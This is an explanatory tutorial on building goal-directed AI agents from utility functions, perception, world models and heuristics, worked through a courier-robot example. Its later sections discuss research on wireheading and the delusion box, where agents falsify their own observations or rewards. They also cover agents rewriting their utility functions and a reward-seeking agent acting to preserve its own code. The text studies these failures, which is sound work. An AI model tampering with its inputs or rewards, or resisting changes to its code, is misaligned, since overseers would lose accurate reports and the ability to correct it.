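# Building a goal-directed AI agent from a utility function, perception and heuristics

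## The parts of a goal-directed agent and what each does

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions based on their likely effects. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define "agent" more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as wheels, a display or a network connection. They offer the concept as a tool for analysis, and it does not help with every system it covers. For example, a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent whose action is to display "4", but this would not help anyone understand calculators.

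At each moment the agent receives an observation, which may contain only part of the truth about the world, and answers with an action. Psychologists speak here of stimuli and responses, control engineers of states and control signals. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, looked for words that belong to no single discipline and settled on "observation" and "action". (Richard Sutton works on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards.)

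One way to build a goal-directed agent is to split it into three parts. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Perception turns observations and past actions into a belief state, the agent's summary of its present situation, often expressed as probabilities. Heuristics are quick rules or learned estimates that rank the options without fully calculating each one's value.

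### The courier robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across an office building and can take either of two corridors. The short corridor gets the parcel there on time, but if the floor is wet, the robot has a 50% chance of damaging it. The long corridor is safe, but the parcel always arrives late. An on-time delivery is worth 10, a late one 8, and a damaged parcel −20 whenever it arrives. A sensor reports the floor as wet or dry and is right 90% of the time in either case. The robot also has a heuristic that favors the short corridor.

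Calculating the probability that the floor is wet also requires knowing how often it is wet to begin with. Suppose it is wet on half of all deliveries. Then the floor has a 90% probability of being wet after a "wet" reading and a 10% probability after a "dry" one. If puddles were rarer, both probabilities would be lower with the same sensor.

The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action *a* and a belief state *b*,

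$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a, b)\, U(o),$$

where *o* runs over the outcomes. On a dry floor the short corridor yields 10. On a wet floor it yields 10 half the time and −20 half the time, which averages −5. If *p* is the probability of a wet floor, the short corridor is therefore worth 10 − 15*p*, against 8 for the long one. The two are equal at *p* = 2/15, or about 13%.

| Sensor reading | Probability that the floor is wet | Short corridor | Long corridor | Higher expected utility |
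|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.1 | 8.5 | 8 | Short |
| Wet | 0.9 | −3.5 | 8 | Long |

The heuristic and the full calculation choose the same option after a dry reading, though the calculation favors it only narrowly, but after a wet reading the calculation strongly favors a different option. This disagreement is a divergence, which means that the heuristics rank the options differently from the utility function given the same beliefs. If the sensor wrongly reports a dry floor and the robot ruins a parcel in the short corridor, that is not a divergence, because the full calculation would have sent the robot the same way.

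The lecture slides *Decisions under Uncertainty* describe a closely related problem, in which a robot can take a short route past some stairs or a longer route that makes an accident less likely. The robot can also choose whether to wear protective pads.

The agent needs numerical utilities because a goal alone doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. "Deliver the parcel intact" does not distinguish an on-time delivery from a late one, and "Deliver it on time" rules out the long corridor even when the short one is under water. Russell and Norvig point out that goals divide the world only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory states, whereas a utility function also determines how much speed to trade for safety and how to weigh a likely small success against an unlikely large one. Ranking the outcomes is not enough either. If the value of a late delivery rises from 8 to 9,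 the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but after a dry reading the long corridor now wins by 9 to 8.5. Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the general rule that preferences have to be quantitative if an agent is to combine them with probabilities.

### The agent that needs no heuristics

With two options and a single decision, the courier robot could manage without its heuristic. It can do the whole calculation in a line. (This makes it a convenient example, since the right answer is always at hand to check the heuristic against.) An agent that did the same in every situation would run a very short program:

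1. List every sequence of actions that is available up to some horizon.
2. Predict, from the present belief state, the outcomes that could follow each sequence and how probable they are.
3. Score each outcome with the utility function and average the scores by probability.
4. Carry out the sequence with the highest average.

If the beliefs and predictions are correct, no other fixed sequence has a higher expected utility than the chosen one. But the first line can take too much computation. If the robot is planning a delivery round of 10 steps, with 30 options at each step (which door, which parcel, what speed), there are 30^10 sequences, or about 590 trillion. A computer that predicted and scored a billion of them every second would need nearly seven days to choose. For a round of 20 steps, it would need about 11 trillion years.

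This count understates the problem, because a sequence fixed in advance ignores what the robot will see on the way. A proper plan has branches, such as going left and then turning back if the floor there is wet. If each step brings one of two sensor readings, a ten-step plan has to specify an action at 1,023 separate points, and there are 30^1023 such plans, a number with 1,512 digits. A sensible program would work backwards through the tree of possible futures, keeping the best action at each point, instead of listing every plan. But with 30 actions and two readings at every step, the tree still has 60^10 ends, or about 600 quadrillion.

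A designer cannot in practice work out all of an agent's actions beforehand and store them. Russell and Norvig consider an agent that looks up its action in a table with one entry for every possible history of observations. Such a table could correctly describe what the agent should do, but even for chess, which they describe as a tiny and well-behaved fragment of the real world, it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. No designer would have time to fill it in, and no agent could learn all the entries from experience. The table also gives the designer no guidance about what to put in it.

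Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe an agent from the outside as a function from histories of observations to actions. The perfectly rational agent is whichever of these functions has the highest expected utility. A particular machine can implement only some of them, because it has to produce each action on time, and the best function is usually not in that set, even if it is computable. A chess program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but by their estimate it might take 10^50 times too long. They propose looking instead for the best program that the machine can actually run, a standard they call bounded optimality.

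Heuristics can shrink the calculation in two ways. An estimate of how good a state is lets the agent stop looking ahead early. If the robot predicts only one step and then estimates the worth of each resulting state, it has 30 numbers to compare, or 27,000 if it predicts three steps. A rule that discards unpromising options narrows the tree. If the robot keeps only the best three options at each step, 59,049 ten-step sequences remain out of 590 trillion.

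Heuristics save computation but make the agent's choices less reliable, which causes most of the difficulties in designing such an agent. If a pruning rule discards an option, the utility function is never applied to it. When the heuristic estimate of a state's value is wrong, the agent compares options using the wrong number, and no deeper search corrects it. According to Arbital, bounded agents cannot evaluate every possible action, so except in very simple cases they do not reach the literal maximum of expected utility.

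### What each part receives and returns

The division into parts is useful only if each part has a definite interface. It helps to count two forms of heuristic, value functions and fast policies, as separate parts. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a state. Reward is a number the agent receives at each step and should maximise in sum or on average, and it is one way of expressing a utility function. A fast policy goes straight from a belief state to an action without looking ahead. "Prefer the short corridor" is a crude policy of this kind, since it ignores the belief state. Search examines the consequences of options before the agent chooses.

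| Part | Receives | Returns | What may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The new observation, the last action, the previous belief state | A new belief state | Experience of which summaries the other parts can use |
| World model | A state and an action | The states that could follow, with probabilities | Observed transitions from one state to the next |
| Utility function | An outcome | A number | The designer |
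| Value function | A belief state, or a belief state with an action | An estimate of future reward | Rewards received; results of search |
| Fast policy | A belief state | An action, or a ranking of actions | The value function; results of search |
| Search | A belief state and the options the heuristics put forward | The chosen action | The designer, who sets its depth and time limit |

Perception has to be quick, so Sutton recommends that the agent compute its summary recursively, from the old summary, the latest observation and the latest action, without going back over the whole history. For an agent that plays Atari video games, the summary may be just the last four frames and the most recent action. In a probabilistic design, it is a distribution over the possible states of the world. Perception also determines how the agent represents its situation. A chess player, for instance, sees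 a position as threats and pawn structure instead of 32 pieces on squares.

A designer should not let the utility function influence the probabilities that perception produces. The utility function may determine which features perception tracks, so that the courier robot tracks the wetness of the floor and ignores the colour of the walls. But the robot should not consider the floor more likely to be dry because a dry floor has higher utility.

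The value function quickly produces a number that is, in Sutton's words, "independent of its justification (like an intuition)", though it may be based on long experience, expert design or a great deal of stored computation. This is its strength, but it also means that one cannot tell from the number alone whether the reasons behind it still hold.

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes planning, its word for search, as using the model to predict what would follow from taking an action in a given state. The value functions then evaluate the predicted results, and these evaluations change the policies and the value functions themselves. Perception, the policy and the value functions must finish on every time step, in the foreground, while planning runs in the background whenever it does not interfere with them. If planning has not finished, the policy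 can recommend a temporising action, much as a chess player waits to move until she is sure. Perception and a policy alone therefore make a minimal agent, which turns observations into actions without looking ahead.

In one turn of the loop, the courier robot's sensor reports "wet", and perception raises the probability of a wet floor from 0.5 to 0.9. The heuristic ranks the short corridor first, and the robot takes it if there is no time to search. If there is time, search evaluates both corridors, using the world model to predict the possible outcomes and the utility function to score them. The result is −3.5 for the short corridor and 8 for the long one, so the robot takes the long one instead. Once it sets off, the sensor produces a new reading and the loop starts again. To improve the robot, a designer can let the search result update the heuristic, so that it ranks the long corridor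 first the next time the sensor reports "wet".

Letting the heuristic change the utility function would be a serious mistake. The robot could then end its disagreement about wet floors by raising the value of a damaged parcel to 10, and every check of one part against the other would find no conflict. Russell and Norvig insist that the standard by which an agent learns should stay fixed and be thought of as outside the agent, because the agent must not adjust it to fit its own behaviour.

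### Why the agent needs a world model

The table has a row that the three-part description lacks. The utility function assigns numbers to outcomes and perception produces a belief about the present, but the agent has to choose among actions. It needs the additional part to connect an action, such as "take the short corridor", with an outcome, such as "damaged parcel".

The world model links actions to their outcomes. In the courier robot it consists of three statements: the short corridor gets parcels there on time, a wet floor in that corridor ruins half of them, and the long corridor is safe but makes them late. Without these statements, the robot could still use the utility function to score past deliveries, but not to choose a corridor for the next one.

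In *Agent*, Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, argues informally that every capable agent must have such a model. Such an agent reliably brings the world into a preferred condition across a wide variety of environments, but actions that help in one environment do harm in another. The agent must therefore use its observations to work out which environment it is in and choose its actions accordingly, which requires some kind of model.

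The argument shows only that the agent's actions must depend on its observations in the right way, which requires perception. A thermostat meets that condition, and so does a robot with the rule "if the sensor reads wet, go the long way", but neither predicts anything. Showing that the agent also needs a model of consequences would take a further premise.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a theorem about agents that receive a goal and then act on it in a world they can observe completely. If such an agent stays within a set margin of the best possible performance across a sufficiently diverse set of simple multi-step goals, its policy contains an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof gives a method for recovering this model by giving the agent one goal after another, observing which actions it picks, and computing from these choices how the world responds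 to actions. The estimate is more accurate for agents that can plan further ahead. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) restates the bound as an error of order 1/√*n* for an agent that can achieve all goals of depth *n*, where deeper goals need more planning. It also extends the result to worlds the agent can observe only partly, and to less general agents.

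These theorems are useful to a designer, within limits. They show that the agent's choices contain information, but not that the agent has a separate component that search could consult. Whether trained systems contain one is an empirical question. The theorems also do not apply to the courier robot's heuristic, which serves one goal with one rule and holds no information about floors. But someone who needs an agent for many goals will end up with a model anyway, and may as well build it as a separate part that can be inspected.

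The world model can reasonably be counted as part of perception, because to keep its estimate of the present up to date, an agent needs to know how the world changes by itself and how its own actions change it. Russell and Norvig accordingly list the model among the inputs of the step that updates the agent's state. If the courier's sensor read "wet" half an hour ago, the courier needs a model of how floors dry to judge whether the floor is still wet. Sutton argues that much of what constitutes a model of the world is already in perception and its representations, so he calls the part that predicts the effects of actions a "transition model" instead of a "world model". According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" is also used for predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and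 actions jointly.

Still, it is useful to separate perception from the world model because they fail in different ways. If the robot mistakes a wet floor for a dry one, its perception is at fault, and a better sensor would help. If it recognises the wet floor but predicts that wet floors do no damage, its world model is at fault, and even a perfect sensor would not protect the parcel. Both faults send the robot down the same corridor, so its behaviour on one delivery will not reveal which one it has. From here on, "perception" means whatever estimates the present, and "world model" means whatever predicts the consequences of an action, even where the two share machinery.

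### Three published designs compared

Other authors have divided the agent into similar parts under different names. Besides the designs of Russell and Norvig and of Sutton, the best known is the one Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, outlined in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). His agent minimises costs instead of maximising utilities, which is only a change of sign.

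| Role | Russell and Norvig: utility-based agent | Sutton: common model | Meta AI: LeCun's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the present | Internal state, updated with the help of a model | Perception, which produces the "subjective state" | Perception, with the world model filling gaps |
| Predicting consequences | Model of how the world evolves and what actions do | Transition model | World model |
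| Utility function | Utility function, inside the agent | Reward, which arrives from outside | Intrinsic cost, hard-wired inside the agent |
| Estimating future reward | No separate part | Value function | Critic, trainable |
| Proposing actions | No separate part (rules appear only in reflex agents) | Reactive policy | Actor |
| Search | Choice of the action with the best expected utility | Planning | Actor, optimising a sequence through the world model and the cost |

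Some terms mean different things to different writers. In LeCun's design, a critic predicts future cost, so it is a value function and therefore a heuristic. In Russell and Norvig's account of learning agents, a critic compares the agent's performance with the fixed standard and sends the result to the component that learns. Training LeCun's critic is routine, but tampering with Russell and Norvig's would corrupt everything that depends on it. Sutton notes that economists use "utility function" for what he calls a value function. Readers therefore have to check each time whether a number represents the agent's goal or only an estimate of how well things are going.

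Two cells under Russell and Norvig are empty because their utility-based agent is the exhaustive agent in outline. It has a model, a utility function and an instruction to maximize utility. They then concede that computational complexity usually makes perfect rationality unattainable. The other two designs include heuristics as a separate part, so they are better guides for building an agent.

Their real disagreement is about where the utility function is located. Sutton puts the source of reward in the world because the signal should lie beyond the agent's direct control. But the agent then receives rewards only for states that actually occur, so when it plans by imagining a trip down the short corridor, it receives nothing for the parcel it imagines breaking. Sutton and colleagues solve this by having the transition model predict the next reward along with the next state. The agent thus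 has a learned estimate of its own utility function, which can be wrong, most easily about states the agent has seldom visited.

LeCun's design avoids this error because the intrinsic cost is part of the agent and can score an imagined state directly. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot or a breach of a hard-coded rule, and training does not change it. The critic predicts the intrinsic cost over the long run. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on the proposal, compares the immutable cost to pain, pleasure and hunger, and changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, carries out only the first action, and repeats the search from the new situation, as in the engineering method called model-predictive control.

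Another module, the configurator, prepares perception, the world model, the actor and the cost for each new task, possibly by adjusting their parameters. In the same list, Meta AI calls the intrinsic cost immutable but also mentions task-specific costs. These statements are compatible if the configurator can change only the task-specific part of the cost. The designer then has to separate the two parts explicitly, because a configurator with access to the whole cost could change the agent's goals. The outline left open how to build and train the configurator.

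### Utility functions inside the agent and outside it

Russell and Subramanian define the utility function over whole histories of the world and treat it as external to both the agent and its environment. They use it to specify the problem that the designer has to solve. Some designs may include an explicit copy of the function, but an agent does not need one.

An agent's score is the average utility of the histories it produces in the environments it might meet, weighted by the probability of each environment. The score depends only on the agent's results, not on how it achieves them. Suppose a courier robot has only the rule "prefer the short corridor". Half its deliveries meet a dry floor and score 10, a quarter meet a wet floor but still score 10, and a quarter score −20, for an average of 2.5. A robot that reads the sensor and calculates every time averages 8.25. A robot that always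 takes the long corridor, with no sensor or calculation, scores nearly as much, at 8.

Russell and Norvig give an example in which the simple agent is the best one. A vacuum cleaner lives in a world of two squares, and its program is to suck if the present square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. If the designer awards one point for each clean square at each time step, and squares stay clean, no agent with the same sensors and actions has a higher expected score, even though the program doesn't represent the points. If the designer also subtracts a point for every move, the same agent does badly because it keeps moving between clean squares, and the designer has to write new rules. An agent with a stored utility function would need only the new penalty added to that function, and it would then find by search that it should stop once both squares are clean.

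A stored utility function makes an agent more flexible but also gives it a new way to fail. Russell and Norvig describe the stored function as an internalisation of the external performance measure, and they guarantee that maximising it is rational by that measure if the two agree. Suppose a courier robot stored −2 for a damaged parcel where its owner meant −20. After a wet reading, it would calculate that the short corridor is worth 4.6 and the long one 8, and would correctly take the long one. The error would change its choice only if the probability of a wet floor lay between about 13% and 33%, as it could after a dry reading from a less reliable sensor. At 30%, the short corridor is worth 8.2 by the stored numbers but 5.5 by the owner's, against 8 for the long one, so the robot would make the wrong choice. Its heuristic would agree with its stored utility function in that case, so no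 internal disagreement would reveal the error, which would lie entirely in what the designer had written down.

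## Specifying what the utility function scores

The courier robot's owner needs a way to set the numbers 10, 8 and −20, and also has to decide what they score. The robot would pursue a different goal depending on whether the owner gives a score of 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, to a scanner reading that indicates an on-time arrival, or to the act of driving down the short corridor.

### How much structure the preferences need

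A preference ordering ranks outcomes from better to worse without specifying by how much. The courier robot's ordering puts an on-time delivery first, a late one second and a damaged parcel last. If the robot knew for certain which outcome each corridor would lead to, it could choose a corridor from the ordering alone. Economists call such preferences ordinal. Any three numbers in descending order represent them equally well, whether 10, 8 and −20 or 3, 2 and 1.

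An ordering can even settle some choices under risk. If two corridors both get parcels there on time and one of them damages fewer, the robot should take that one whatever the numbers are. But an ordering cannot settle a choice between a safe, middling outcome and a gamble on something better or worse. Suppose the short corridor carries a 35% chance of damage:

| Value of a damaged parcel | Short corridor | Long corridor | Choice |
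|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × (−20) = −0.5 | 8 | Long |
| 5 | 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 5 = 8.25 | 8 | Short |

Both rows rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the robot takes a different corridor under each. It therefore needs cardinal preferences, which specify the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that four conditions on an agent's preferences are enough to yield cardinal numbers. The conditions concern prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states them roughly as follows, where A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B:

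- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Continuity.** If A ≻ B ≻ C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. For the courier, a small enough risk of damage is worth taking to be on time, and a large enough one is not.
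- **Independence.** If A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C for any third prospect C and any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1. If the robot prefers the long corridor, it should still prefer it when there is a 10% chance that a fire drill will cancel the delivery either way.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent meets all four conditions exactly when some function on outcomes always has a higher expected value for the prospect the agent prefers. This utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so adding 5 to every utility or doubling them all changes none of the agent's choices.

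The proof also shows how to find the numbers. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *q* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *q* and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that *q* exists. Independence then permits replacing each outcome in a prospect with its equivalent gamble, so every prospect reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and the agent prefers the prospect with the higher chance.

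For the courier, *q* for a late delivery is 14/15. Its owner would accept a risk of damage of up to 1 in 15, or about 7%, to have a parcel arrive on time. An owner who values a damaged parcel at 5 has a *q* of 0.6 and would accept a risk of up to 40%. The 35% risk in the table falls between these limits, which is why the two owners disagree about it.

A designer who needs the numbers should therefore ask about risks, for example "What chance of damage would you accept to avoid being late?" That question has a definite answer, whereas "How bad is a damaged parcel on a scale from −20 to 10?" does not, because the scale is arbitrary. Calling an on-time delivery 25% better than a late one is also meaningless, since moving the zero point changes the percentage. But the drop from late to damaged is 14 times the drop from on time to late, and this ratio stays the same whatever zero point and unit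 the designer chooses.

The theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from an agent's preferences, but in a three-part design the probabilities come from perception and the world model.

### Whether a competent agent has to meet the conditions

The usual argument that capable agents will behave as if they were maximising expected utility relies on the threat of exploitation. A robot that prefers route A to B, B to C and C to A would use a little battery charge on each switch and end up back on its original route with less charge. Capable agents would presumably avoid such losses. If every breach of the four conditions exposes an agent to a sure loss of this kind, capable agents will meet the conditions and so behave like expected utility maximisers.

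Bales, of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks this argument fails because nobody has found a way to inflict a sure loss on an agent merely for violating continuity. A robot that refuses to risk any damage to be on time might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, and the same to remove a risk of 0.1% or 0.001%. The robot removes a risk each time it pays, so these payments aren't a sure loss, though they may look foolish.

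He also doubts that competent agents will avoid every possible exploitation. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if each director's ranking is consistent, and companies do well anyway. Exploitable preferences harm an agent only if somebody knows about them and has the means and motive to profit. Perfect consistency doesn't protect against fraud, threats or better-informed traders, and achieving it takes computation and development effort that could go into something more useful.

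His last objection is that we would learn nothing from the conclusion about how the agent behaves, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that drives into walls all day maximises a function that awards a point for each action the robot performs and nothing for any other action.

Bales himself sketches a weaker claim that the objections leave open. Pressure to be competent may push agents towards approximate maximisation, especially in situations they meet often or in which others are likely to exploit them. Continuity can serve as a simplifying assumption. The model becomes informative once there are independent grounds for limiting which utility functions the agent could have.

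A designer already has such grounds. Bales is criticising predictions about future systems whose goals nobody knows, whereas the courier's owner chooses the outcomes and the numbers. The agent still has to do the computing, but heuristics are there to reduce it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gives a plainer reason to want the first two conditions, which is that incomplete or cyclic preferences may not single out a best option. Hibbard also points out that a utility function can resolve conflicts between rules, such as "be on time" and "protect the parcel". The objections do apply to a competent system that nobody gave a utility function, because its competence alone doesn't prove that it has one.

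### Four things the function could score

The theorem is silent about what counts as an outcome. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes four kinds of things that a utility function can score, which for the courier robot would look like this:

| Domain | What earns the robot its score | Easiest way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A scanner reading of "delivered intact" | Make the scanner show that reading |
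| The agent's internal states | The robot's confidence that it has delivered the parcel | Raise the confidence directly |
| Actions | Driving the route and opening the hatch | Go through the motions without a parcel |
| States of the world, as modelled | An intact parcel at its destination | Deliver it, provided the model is accurate |

Its examples include a video-game agent that values the sight of a high score, a "happiness bot" that cares only about being happy, a "twitch-bot" that cares only about twitching, and a machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the world. One function can also combine several domains. A person who wants to improve the world but refuses to lie scores both outcomes and actions, and a designer could also score the courier's deliveries and penalise it for entering a restricted area.

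Simple tests may not show whether an agent's utility function scores observations or states of the environment. In many toy problems each observation corresponds to exactly one state, so an agent that values the observation behaves just like one that values the state. They behave differently only when the agent can get the observation without the state.

The last row of the table includes "as modelled" because no agent has direct access to the world. *Values*, a short text on the theory of agents, stresses that an agent's values must ultimately refer to its world model. That model is usually compressed and partly wrong, and it may change so much as the agent learns that the old values no longer fit it. Scoring the modelled world still differs from scoring an internal state. A robot that values its own confidence gains by erasing its doubts, while a robot that values the parcel's modelled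 condition uses its present model to predict that erasing its doubts would not improve that condition.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines agents that can alter their own inputs. It places an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of its environment. The environment produces an observation *o*ᵉ, the box applies a function *d* to it, and the agent receives *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ). At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but every action of the agent has two parts, one that affects the environment and one that reprograms the box. The box stands for any means by which an agent could alter its own inputs, such as tampering with the hardware that issues rewards. The courier might tape a photograph of an intact parcel over its camera.

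Take an agent whose utility is the reward it observes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the existence of a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects from honest work. By programming the box to show a constant reward of 1, it can expect at least *P*. Honest work is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that it earns full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

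$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

The courier that reads its sensor and calculates every time averages 8.25, which is about 0.94 on a scale where a damaged parcel is 0 and an on-time delivery is 1. If it valued observed reward, it would start falsifying its reward by the time it was 94.5% sure that it could. The less reward an agent expects from honest work, the less sure it needs to be, and only an agent that already expects perfect reward has nothing to gain from falsifying it.

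Ring and Orseau conclude that two other agents would also use the box. One has a goal that depends only on its observations, so it programs the box to show it the goal. The other gains utility by predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce something predictable. Both have to replace their real observations to do this, whereas the reward-driven agent can falsify the reward and leave the rest of its input intact. But an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

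Ring and Orseau support these results, which they call "statements", with arguments rather than full proofs. Their agents also have unlimited computing power, so an ordinary robot might never discover its delusion box. Deluded agents may still be harmful. In a special case where the environment can also overwrite the agent's program, Ring and Orseau argue that the best reward-driven agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because it must survive to keep receiving its falsified reward.

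*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) locates the problem by separating three quantities ("wireheading" is the common name for this kind of self-delusion, after rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains). The first is the true utility *u*\*(*s*) of a state *s*. The second is the inner reward, which a judge issues after looking at the state, as when a chess judge awards 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The third is the observed reward, which the agent receives. The inner and observed rewards are equal in an honest state, but in a delusional state the agent can observe a reward of 1 when the judge awards −1. An agent that maximises observed reward therefore pursues the true utility only as long as nothing interferes with the reward between the judge and the agent.

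### Hibbard's model-based utility function

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the environment instead of from its observations. He compares this with his own concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. The construction has four steps:

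1. **Learn a model.** From the history *h* of its actions and observations, the agent picks the program *q* that best explains them, λ(*h*) = argmax *P*(*h* | *q*) ρ(*q*). The prior ρ(*q*) favours shorter programs. Call the winner *q*₀. Until the model is good enough, a separate training function directs the agent to explore.
2. **Match the specification.** The designer describes in advance what matters, for example "the parcel for room 12" and "intact". An algorithm looks for the variables in *q*₀ that fit the description. The result is a function *u*_{*q*₀}(*h*, *z*), where *z* is one possible history of the model's hidden variables.
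3. **Average over what the agent does not know.** The utility of a history is

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

4. **Choose actions** that lead to the highest expected utility over future histories.

If the courier's model gives a 90% probability that the parcel arrived intact and on time and a 10% probability that it is damaged, the third step yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Taping a photograph over the camera does not change this result, because the model records that the camera now shows a photograph.

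Hibbard tested the idea on a small environment with three hidden on-off variables. They normally follow a fixed pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It can also flip a switch that replaces both readings with values it chooses. His proposition is that the agent, once it has learned the correct model, will leave the switch alone. Its utility is the probability that its guess is right, which it can keep high only by watching the two visible variables. With the switch on, its old readings become less reliable as the random errors accumulate. In a second example, where the agent's score depends on a variable it can observe directly, it averages 0.875 per step with honest observation and 0.5 with self-delusion.

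Suppose a switch would make the courier robot's floor sensor report "dry" forever. The robot would flip it if its utility function valued dry readings. Under a model-based utility function, the jammed sensor would carry no information, so the robot's probability of a wet floor would stay at 0.5 and its best option would be to take the long corridor every time, for an average of 8. It averages 8.25 with the working sensor, so flipping the switch would lower its average by 0.25 per delivery.

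This result depends on the matching step and on the accuracy of the model. If nothing in the learned model fits the description, or several things do, the agent fails or has to keep looking. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) illustrates the need for an accurate model with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. To prevent self-delusion, the model has to include the means of deception. A courier that had never learned what tape does to a lens would trust the photograph and count the parcel as delivered.

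Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the point for agents in general. He adds that in an environment without randomness, an agent with a correct model no longer needs to observe, so it loses its reason to keep its sensors accurate. But such an agent would be indifferent to the switch, since false readings would not raise its utility either.

An agent might also get around the construction by rewriting its utility function. Hibbard proves that it will not if it discounts future utility at a constant rate, the environment cannot read or change its program, and it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. This is because the agent judges any rewrite by its present function. Suppose the courier considers raising the value of a damaged parcel to 10. Its future self would then take the short corridor after a "wet" reading. The present function values that choice at −3.5, against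 8 for the alternative, so the present robot rejects the change. The condition about the environment is demanding because people and other machines can reach the hardware that stores a real robot's program.

### Whether the agent has to learn its utility function

Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists but does not describe one. Some critics of fixed utility functions think this assumption leaves out the hardest part of the problem. An agent that plans by search has to score whatever states its world model generates, including many that nobody has seen. The critics argue that no designer can supply a ready-made function that does this for a complex goal in the real world.

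If the designer defines the utility function on observations, they have to know in advance what success looks like through every sensor. A parcel stops counting when it leaves the camera's view, so the robot has a reason to keep watching parcels it has already delivered, and a new camera makes the function useless. Defining the function on the agent's model of the world solves the problem of parcels out of view, but the designer then has to write the function in terms of a representation that the agent has not yet formed. For a very capable agent, that would mean understanding in advance how it will think.

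The critics conclude that a general agent must learn its utility function from examples of states and their scores, much as an image classifier learns from labelled pictures. Board games are an exception, because their rules fix both the possible states and what counts as winning. Hibbard similarly distinguishes environments that a designer can model completely in advance, such as chess, from those where the designer knows only some of what the agent will find, such as the physical world.

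This argument rests on difficulty and doesn't prove impossibility, but it is hard to dismiss. Even "damaged" is difficult to define for every box, bag and envelope, and a classifier trained on photographs of parcels would probably do better than any rule the owner could write. But the argument tends to conflate reward, value and utility, which makes it look stronger than it is.

One example of an agent with a fixed utility function is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, which is optimal but impossible to compute. AIXI receives its reward as part of its observations and learns to predict it. In Ring and Orseau's notation, its utility function returns the latest reward, so nobody has to solve the difficult problem of writing a function that can score any state of the world. However, AIXI is vulnerable to the delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its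 own observations, because it can use the box to give itself high rewards.

Programs that play Go learn to score positions with a value function, which estimates which side will win. The utility function is winning, and training doesn't change it. Evidence that agents have to learn value functions is therefore evidence about heuristics.

One can defend treating reward and utility as the same thing, since in a finite problem a designer can construct rewards that represent any given ordering of states. The distinction matters most when part of the agent has to change. Every update to the learned scores changes the agent's goals if those scores are its utility function, but if they only estimate a fixed utility function, an update can correct a mistake, and it makes sense to ask whether it did. The courier's owner can set the scores of 10, 8 and −20 once and let the robot learn to recognise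 damage. If the robot then classifies a crushed box as intact, the owner knows to retrain the damage classifier.

The numbers themselves can also be open to learning without giving up a fixed target. Hibbard describes a proposal by Dewey (2011) in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and learns from observed behaviour how probable each one is. Suppose the courier doesn't know whether its owner values a damaged parcel at −20 or at 5, and the short corridor carries the 35% risk of damage. If *w* is the probability of −20, the short corridor is worth −0.5*w* + 8.25(1 − *w*), which is less than 8 whenever *w* exceeds about 3%. The robot should take the long corridor unless it is at least 97% sure that its owner hardly minds damage. (Averaging the two functions is legitimate here only because both give 10 to an on-time delivery and 8 to a late one. Without such a common scale,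 the zero point and unit of each would be arbitrary, and so would the average.)

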